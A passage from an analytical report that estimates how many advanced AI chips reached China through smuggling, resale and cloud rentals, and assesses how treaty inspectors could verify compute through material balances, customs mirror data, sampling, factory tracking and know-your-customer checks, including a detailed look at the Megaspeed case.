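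*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extends the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025 but must have meant April 2026, because the article covers all of 2025 and discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026 as recent news.

The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The yearly medians need not add up to the median for both years.

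| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
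| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Part of the difference in H100e comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS model, which had more of the slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does.

The medians differ by less than a factor of two, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses the CNAS median of about 140,000 chips and counts each one as an H100e. Epoch AI uses the CNAS vendor model for the resale part of its estimate. For 2025, both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk use the *Financial Times* figure and the Supermicro indictment. If Grunewald and Fist overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, all three totals are too high.

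A single news story can also change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their later median for 2024 is eleven times as high.

ChinaTalk reports one comparison between methods that its writers developed separately. Adding up all the compute that China owns or can reach remotely gave about 2.8 million H100e, and a colleague who worked from what Chinese AI models would need for training and use got nearly the same number. This match is very weak evidence about smuggling, because the first method's 90% interval for the total runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Leaving out the smuggled chips would lower the total to about 2.4 million, and doubling them would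 raise it to about 3.3 million, both of which are within that interval.

Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's Nvidia chips cannot serve as a check either, because Epoch AI added its own smuggling estimates to the data on April 30, 2026.

### Capture-recapture

There is a way to estimate a detection rate without borrowing one from tax evasion. Ecologists use it to count fish. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish, of which 20 have marks. A quarter of the second catch had been in the first, so the first catch probably took about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400. In general, if the two catches are *n*₁ and *n*₂ and *m* fish appear in both, the total is

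*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For smuggled chips, the diversion records could serve as the first catch and the resale records as the second. The share of resold chips that also appear in the diversion records would then estimate the detection rate.

The overlap, *m*, is unknown. Epoch AI says it is unclear how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* report also appear in the Supermicro indictment. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, but also ones from Dell and Asus, without giving proportions. Even a Supermicro server could have come through a different smuggler. If half of the newspaper's 44,000 H100e were already among the 282,000 in the diversion list, the formula would give a total of about 560,000. If a tenth were, it would give 2.8 million. The unknown overlap makes the total even less certain than the assumed detection rate does.

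Knowing the overlap would help, but the formula also assumes that appearing in one set of records doesn't make a chip more likely to appear in the other. Very large schemes attract both prosecutors and reporters, which makes the overlap too big and the estimated total too low. Five of the cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists because press investigations covered the import and the sale of the same chips, so an analyst can't use those matches to estimate the detection rate.

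Serial numbers would at least show which chips appear twice. The *New York Times* has traced nearly 400 servers in China by serial number, and prosecutors may well have the serial numbers of the servers that Company-1 bought. Comparing the two lists would give a real value of *m*. But the servers the *Times* traced all went through three companies, so statistically they are closer to three observations than to 400. A treaty with a chip registry would make such comparisons much easier, if inspectors had at least two independent ways of finding hidden hardware.

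### Cases revealed after April 2026

Cases discovered after the model was made can partly test its detection rate. Later discoveries about the same period can't total more than the compute that was still undetected in April 2026. With 150,000 confirmed H100e, a detection rate of 80% would leave 37,500 undetected, while a rate of 25% would leave 450,000.

The Lui case is consistent with either rate, because its shipments date from 2023 and 2024 and even the high estimate of 8,500 chips is far below 37,500. The Taiwanese case is even smaller.

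A much larger allegation appeared in November 2026. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, *The Information* reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore, which it linked to Megaspeed, had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips (H100s, H200s and some A100s) into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the claim, but the implied price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible because it is close to what Lui paid.

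If the allegation is true and all the chips moved before 2026, the detection rate in April was at most about 38% (150,000 divided by 390,000). That would rule out the upper part of Epoch AI's range and leave 25% possible. The limit would be higher if Epoch AI had already listed some of these chips as missing from Megaspeed, but the overlap is probably small because the missing chips were mostly Blackwells.

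The allegation would be weaker evidence about the total. An analyst who added the 240,000 to the confirmed cases and kept the detection rate at 25% would estimate a total of nearly 1.6 million H100e. One who used the same evidence but kept Epoch AI's median total would conclude that 59% of the smuggling had now been detected. The detection rate for a fixed past period can only rise as more cases surface, so applying April's 25% to December's list makes little sense.

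The detection rate also depends on who is doing the detecting. Epoch AI counts what has become public, but governments often know earlier. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in May 2025, according to Business Today, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. A treaty body with access to national intelligence might detect more of the same smuggling than the public does, though governments don't always share what they know.

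None of the three models covers smuggling after 2025, but the trade has continued. Outlook India reports that Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. Those chips were stopped on the way, so they don't belong in a count of what reached China. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in November 2026, and that their purchases are public record.

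## Production, ownership and trade records

Unlike the smuggling models, a material balance can show that chips are missing even if nobody has caught a smuggler. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades, and their experience roughly indicates how accurate the records have to be.

### Material balance in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It divides nuclear sites into accounting areas and balances the books for each one. The operator reports how much material was there at the beginning of the period (*B*), how much came in (*I*), how much went out (*O*) and how much was there at the end (*E*). The material unaccounted for (MUF) is

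MUF = *B* + *I* − *O* − *E*

This would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were stolen. It rarely is at plants that handle plutonium as a powder or liquid, because scales have errors and some of the material sticks to the equipment. In 1994 it emerged that a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 70 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Most of the missing plutonium turned out to be dust inside the plant's equipment, and the operator took about two years to recover it.

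Inspectors therefore ask whether the remainder is larger than measurement error could explain. If the production count and the count of located material have independent standard errors *σ*ₚ and *σ*ₗ, the standard error of the difference is

*σ* = √(*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₗ²)

If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when the remainder exceeds about 1.65*σ*. The missing quantity has to be twice that, about 3.3*σ*, to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

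This standard is hard to meet for AI chips. If both counts are around 20 million H100e and each has a standard error of 1%, *σ* is about 280,000 H100e. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of noticing a hidden stock of about 930,000 H100e. To have the same chance of noticing 10,000 H100e, they would need a standard error of about 0.01% in each count.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate objects with serial numbers. At most power reactors, inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies, so measurement error can't explain a missing one. A verification regime with access to manufacturers' records could count chips in the same way. Public estimates can't use this method because they infer the number of chips from company revenues.

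### The balance for AI chips

Of the 4.5 million chips left over from their total of 20.2 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The figures of 20.2 million and 1.12 million are labelled as chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. It also puts Chinese companies' share of global computing power at just over 5%, and 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million.

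The number of physical chips could be quite different from the number of H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A million H20s amount to only about 150,000 H100e. A missing million H100e could therefore be about 440,000 of Nvidia's B200s or more than 3 million A100s, and an inspector would need to know which to look for.

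Epoch AI has no list of buyers, so it estimates each company's share. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia attributes about half of its data center revenue to its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides this half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown so fast. Chips that it can't assign to anyone go into a category called "Other", which is the source of the 3.36 million figure.

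Most of the compute in "Other" is probably legitimate. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and projects backed by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centers. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that would be 850,000 H100e, a quarter of the category. This supports their view that further work could trace much of the remainder, but they give no calculation for their estimate that about a million H100e would remain untraced.

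Epoch AI's corrections are as large as that estimate. On April 15, 2026, it found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". According to its *Changelog* (2026), the mistake had inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e, about 5% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten may well have used the uncorrected data, because their figure for China seems to predate Epoch AI's addition of smuggled chips two weeks later. If so, the mistake accounts for almost a third of their 3.36 million H100e.

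Even without mistakes, the estimates are too uncertain to detect one million missing H100e. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e.

### Does a million bound the largest hidden cluster?

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million H100e as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is sound in principle, since a cluster can't contain more chips than are missing in total. But a negotiator needs a bound that holds even if the guesses behind it are wrong, and the million depends on a guess about how many chips further work could trace. Without that guess, the remainder is 4.5 million H100e, and that figure has its own errors.

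Some hidden chips could also be among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced, because it assigns chips to the company that bought them and doesn't check where they are now. If one of those companies secretly passed servers on, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case, the data would still list that company as the owner. The world total also omits chips that Nvidia and other vendors have made but not yet sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

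A bound of a million H100e would offer little reassurance, because that many chips running at 40% of full speed would reach 10²⁷ operations, the loosest proposed training cap, in about a month. A single cluster of that size would draw about a gigawatt, which would make it hard to hide, but the owner could spread the chips over many buildings.

The stock has grown a lot since Koopmanschap and Barten calculated their balance. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it rose from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 40 million by the end of September 2026. A 5% error would then be about 2 million H100e.

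Growth this fast also means that many chips are counted before they are running. At that rate, the industry was adding roughly 700,000 H100e a week by September 2026. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not run in a data center until weeks or months later. A two-week delay would leave about 1.4 million H100e in warehouses, factories and trucks, even if everyone was following the rules.

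A treaty could reduce all of these errors by requiring manufacturers to hand over their shipping records. It is hard to judge from public data how well a balance would work with those records, but the data do show that outsiders can't currently use a balance to rule out a hidden stock large enough to matter.

### The Malaysian trade gap

An international shipment should appear in two countries' customs records, as an export in one and an import in the other. Economists call these paired figures mirror statistics, and a large gap between them suggests that at least one country misrecorded something. Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's smuggling report, used this method in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary in *Geopolitics of AI*, she found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.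 She concludes that the pattern is consistent with smugglers moving about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

The direction of the gap fits this explanation. Importers had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since resale is legal in China, but exporters in Malaysia had a reason to hide the destination because their suppliers had usually made them promise not to ship to China.

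Two innocent explanations account for little of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't, but these costs normally add a few percent to the price of a server and would have to add more than 500% to explain the gap. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January can't explain much of a two-year total either.

Indirect routes are a more serious possibility. China generally records the country where imported goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. International trade statistics also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas (AEI, *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, 2025). So if a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells them to a buyer in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

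This kind of trade has affected much larger statistics. CFR's *China's Customs BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* reports that from 2010 to 2019 the United States recorded on average about 14% more imports from China than China recorded as exports to it, and that trade through Hong Kong traditionally pushed the gap in this direction. A 14% gap would explain only about $84 million of the Malaysian difference. However, many errors cancel out across the thousands of products in US–China trade. A single product from a smaller country could easily have a much larger gap if a few dealers handled most of it.

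Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help to test whether indirect routes through those places explain the gap. If the exports totalled much less than $3.2 billion over the two years, the routes could not account for it. A total above that figure would make the explanation plausible, though some of that trade could also be smuggling, as Hong Kong appears in several of the prosecutions.

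Malaysian customs may also have recorded the same servers under a different heading, such as computer parts. Malaysia's records should then show more exports of parts to China than China recorded receiving. Such a gap wouldn't prove that the mistake was innocent, because smugglers also mislabel goods. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the 30 AI servers Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 had paperwork describing them as electric components.

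Finally, the missing exports may be ordinary servers without AI chips. Customs records often include weight, which could help settle this. A standard H100 server weighs about 130 kg and cost Lui about $281,500. That is over $2,000 per kilogram, several times the figure for a typical server.

The gap is strong evidence that Malaysia's records miss most of the servers that China recorded as coming from there. It is weaker evidence that these were smuggled AI servers, because either rerouting or mislabeling could be large enough to explain the gap. If the whole $3.2 billion was for AI servers, it would buy about 91,000 H100s at Lui's price, or about 140,000 H100e at the prices and chip mix that Epoch AI assumed for the *Financial Times* report. That is 14% to 21% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China.

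C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much less when it examined individual transactions. In records from 2022 to 2025, it identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Some of the valuable shipments in its data had no recorded weight or freight cost, so the weight test would not work on them.

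An analyst could also treat Malaysia as a single accounting area, as the IAEA would treat part of a nuclear plant, and compare the servers that came in with those that left and those now in data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. That month's exports could supply more than half of the $3.2 billion. But Malaysia was also building data centers at the time, and the analyst can't complete the comparison without a count of the servers inside them.

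Analysts can also use customs data to check national totals. In October 2026 Epoch AI used such data to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Its ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips, had put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. On a stock of 20 million H100e, the difference would be about a million H100e, which is the same order of magnitude as the smuggling estimate. But the two shares cover different periods, and one measures where chips went while the other measures who owns them. An error of one percentage point in either share would shift the difference by 200,000 H100e.

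These comparisons would be less useful against a government that was breaking a treaty. The Malaysian gap is visible only because China recorded the imports. A state with a covert project controls its own customs service and could leave the servers out of its statistics. If the exporter hid them too, there would be no gap. A small gap can also result from larger errors that cancel out. CFR finds that the US–China gap for 2018 to 2024 adds up to only 1.3%, but this is because it changed direction around 2020.

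### Checking declarations by sampling

To check a declaration, inspectors don't need to examine every chip on it. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a long list is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are missing, 300 checks will find one only about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The length of the list hardly matters, so 300 checks work almost as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

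The number of checks needed depends on how many missing chips would be dangerous. Just 5,000 H100s could exceed the strictest proposed training cap within a week. That is 0.5% of a declared inventory of a million chips, and about 600 checks would have a 95% chance of revealing that chips were missing.

The formula assumes that chips go missing independently. Thieves are more likely to take whole servers, in which case checking all eight chips in a server reveals no more than checking one. Inspectors who examined 304 chips in 38 servers would then have about a 32% chance of finding a 1% loss, instead of the 95% the formula gives.

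Sampling also works badly if inspectors can't recognize replicas. If they spot only one replica in five, the chance of detecting a 1% loss with 300 checks falls from 95% to 45%. To detect replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case, inspectors would need to switch on the machines they sampled.

Inspectors would also find chips missing where nobody had cheated. If 0.5% of chips are away for repair at any given time, inspectors who check 300 chips will find at least one missing 78% of the time. To avoid false alarms at most large sites, they would need a record of every removal and some way to confirm it.

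These checks cannot find undeclared chips, because inspectors draw their sample from the owner's list. An owner with 100,000 chips who declares 90,000 will pass no matter how many checks the inspectors make.

Sampling from the manufacturers' shipping records instead would partly solve this problem. Suppose factories had made 10 million chips, and inspectors picked 3,000 serial numbers at random and asked where each chip was. If they could locate all but 15, they would estimate that 0.5% of the chips, or 50,000, were missing, with a margin of error of about 25,000. This estimate would be far more precise than one based on the public ownership data. The inspectors would still have to find out which of the missing chips were broken or scrapped, and they would need honest records from every factory.

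### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should focus on tracking chips rather than count on detecting secret data centers. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a covert project may not need a large building. Scher and Thiergart mention sites with around 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large training run.

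Nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips depend on the same few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Stationing inspectors at these companies' plants is much easier than searching every warehouse in a large country.

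Under Scher and Thiergart's approach, inspectors first locate each chip, either as it leaves the factory or through a declaration that they verify in person. They then make sure it stays there, which they could do with existing technology by using security cameras and repeat visits. Alternatively, the chip could report its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the device that answered is near the server. This method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then reply in its place.

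Component records can help check the factories' own reports. Every AI chip of a given model needs a known amount of memory and packaging, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch estimates the amounts each chip designer uses. If memory companies had sold enough memory for 10 million chips while designers reported making only 9 million, inspectors would have a reason to look for the other million. Some of the difference could be spare stock or failed parts.

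Chips that manufacturers have already sold are much harder to track. For example, after a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced its serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had legally shipped the rack as a sample in late 2025, with the required export permits and agreements against resale. Gigabyte's records identified the first buyer but not how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai, so the company has had to ask the customer to explain.

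If the world's stock of AI compute keeps doubling every nine months, as it has recently, chips made before tracking began would supply only about 6% of it three years later. But an agreement to restrain AI might well cap chip production, and the old chips would then remain a large share for much longer. Even if their share did shrink, a few thousand of them would be enough to break a strict cap on compute.

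China's own chips are the other large gap. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Still, if Nvidia ships 15 million H100e in 2026, which is a guess based on recent growth, 4% would be 600,000 H100e. A single year of Huawei's production could then be almost as large as everything Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025.

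TSMC's current records would not show chips that Huawei makes in Chinese factories. Sales of foreign memory might indicate how many chips Huawei could make, but only until China produces enough memory of its own. After that, inspectors would need access to the Chinese plants. As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors can't track, which China would have to accept as part of the agreement.

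## Compute rented or diverted through cloud providers

A cloud provider can divert chips to a restricted user, or keep them in its data center and rent them to that user over the internet. An inspector who counts the chips could discover the diversion but not the rental.

### The law on moving chips and on renting them

US law has restricted shipping advanced chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 it generally allowed Chinese companies to rent them abroad. Cloud companies had relied for nearly twenty years on the understanding that their services were not exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent arranged to rent 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

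The BIS rule of November 19, 2026 restricts cloud rentals indirectly, through hardware licenses, and only above about 750 H100s per data center. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach the strictest proposed training cap, 10²⁴ operations, and over a year to reach 10²⁵. A treaty with the 10²⁴ cap would therefore need a much lower limit on H100s.

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together toward the limit, and that existing data centers above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The license applications could give BIS its first systematic list of large Chinese tenants, though the list would cover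 only providers that apply.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The same article cites a CNBC report that Nvidia won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Under that limit, a provider with 36,000 Blackwell chips could rent 18,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than fifty times the computing power that BIS allows without a license.

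### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, may have both rented and diverted compute to Chinese users. According to Thairath Online, it was once the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, which sold it to a firm controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) show that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

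The same filings show less than $1 million of cash going into investments in 2024. A cloud company that pays cash for its own servers would normally record the payments as investments. Servers bought on credit or for resale would not appear there, so the figure is odd but doesn't prove anything.

The figure of 136,000 imported chips comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data for 2023 to November 2025. The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were Blackwells. At the average import price of about $34,000, the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites would be worth $1.7 billion.

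The gap could have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed may have had chips in storage while it waited for space and electricity, though leaving $1.7 billion of hardware idle for long would be very expensive. Some chips may also have arrived after Nvidia's count. But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, which should have kept late deliveries small unless resellers continued to supply it.

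Double counting could also explain part of the gap. If Megaspeed imported a server into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia, both customs services would have recorded an import. Malaysia has required a permit for such exports since July 2025, and its trade ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Lawful transfers could therefore have contributed only if they happened before then. Nvidia may also have missed a site. An inspector with the serial numbers of all 136,000 chips could test each of these explanations, but nobody has published the results of such a check.

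Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* reports that in November 2026 the company said the allegations lacked verifiable evidence and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate internally. Nvidia had earlier said that it found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but Nvidia was hardly neutral, since Megaspeed was a large customer. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang.

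US investigators have not publicly resolved the case. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection, but Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the government's November 2026 statement announced no charges. On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so sellers now need a license to supply them with restricted technology. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that chips went to China.

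Officials also disagree about which chips the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says it omits a footnote needed to cover chips made outside the United States, which include most of Nvidia's. BIS rejects that reading, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

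Malaysia is checking whether chips left the country illegally. Singapore is also still investigating, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it was looking at breaches of Singapore's own laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. A conviction there might not show where the chips went.

The case could be evidence about diversion by a state if Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence, as some US officials suspect. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have not reached a conclusion, according to CNN reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

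Megaspeed rents capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to MEXC, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. This was legal at the time, but it means that Alibaba was using some of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, so those chips would matter even if Megaspeed could account for all 50,000 missing ones.

### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, mostly from US-headquartered providers. The estimate dates from May 2026, before the new BIS rule. King calculated the upper bound by subtracting the chips that Chinese companies probably could not rent from all chips sold.

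| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies without cloud services | 16 million |
| After removing the capacity that US frontier AI labs use | 11 million |
| After sorting the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

The result is the total amount available to rent, so Chinese companies could use all of it only if no other commercial customer were renting any. The estimate also depends on the "Other" category, which includes cloud companies outside the United States, so not all of the 9 million belongs to US-headquartered providers.

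King's lower bound counts only deals that journalists and companies have reported, just as *D* in the smuggling estimates counts only known cases. It could be too high for a given date if some of the reported capacity was still under construction.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was to rent a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The cluster would supply roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, about an eighth of King's lower bound.

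The range is so wide because the low end includes only the compute Chinese companies are known to rent, while the high end includes everything they might conceivably rent. The providers' billing records contain the data needed to narrow it, but when ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would say.

The true figure is probably much closer to 670,000 H100e than to 3 million. To reach 3 million, Chinese companies would have to rent a third of all the capacity that King considers available, and somebody would probably have noticed. King also considers 670,000 the likelier figure, if the reports are accurate. But that is only about 7% of the 9 million H100e available to rent. If Chinese companies were secretly renting another 5% of the 9 million, their total would rise by two-thirds.

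### China's supply by source

ChinaTalk estimates China's total supply at 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. ChinaTalk builds this total from four sources and gives a 90% interval for each.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
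| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. These purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, which together provide only 224,000 H100e of compute. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chips, though ChinaTalk doubts that these chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

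Remote access is the largest source and has the widest range in absolute terms. ChinaTalk again used a Monte Carlo simulation, with a range for each known cluster abroad. The most uncertain was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the US company Oracle runs for ByteDance. The simulation then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. That multiplier is a guess, much like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate agrees with King's 670,000, but this is limited support for either figure because both start from public reports of many of the same kinds of deals.

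The interval for the total is too wide if the errors in the four sources are independent. Its ends match the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends, but independent errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction. A rough calculation with independent errors gives about 2.2 million to 4 million H100e. That range would be too narrow if a common mistake affects several sources, such as reporters exaggerating both smuggling and rentals.

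Chinese companies can probably use the remote chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, makes this unlikely. During training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same data center, and the company in China only has to send instructions and collect the results. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

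More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore outside China but could still support a large training run. Treaty inspectors who counted chips only on Chinese territory would miss it, even if China declared all the compute it had there.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows which account is renting its chips. It usually has a billing name and address, payment details and the IP addresses the customer connects from, but finding out who is behind the account is harder. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring providers to verify customers' identities much as banks do, and to report foreign customers who train large AI models, according to Mayer Brown (2024). More than two years later, ChinaTalk was still calling on the government to adopt such a scheme.

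Such "know your customer" checks work only if they identify the real owner. Megaspeed's filings name a Singapore parent company and two Singaporean officers, so a check limited to those filings would have found no connection to China. The new BIS rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, and suppliers also have to consider whether an intermediary is renting on someone else's behalf. A covert project could set up new companies to pass these checks.

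A cloud provider can learn something about a customer's work without reading the code or data. It knows how many chips the customer reserved and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations. It also tracks electricity use and traffic between servers, and some providers record how busy each chip is.

Providers can judge the size of a job from these records much better than its purpose. The BIS rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users, unless they include generative models. But a large recommender system and a language model can both keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so the provider may have to rely on what the customer reports to tell them apart.

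### Detecting split workloads

A customer could also avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a large training job so that no part exceeds it. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this compute structuring, after the way money launderers divide a large payment into small ones. The parts can run one after another or at the same time, and the customer may also try to disguise the work as something other than AI training. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* proposes a way to catch the practice.

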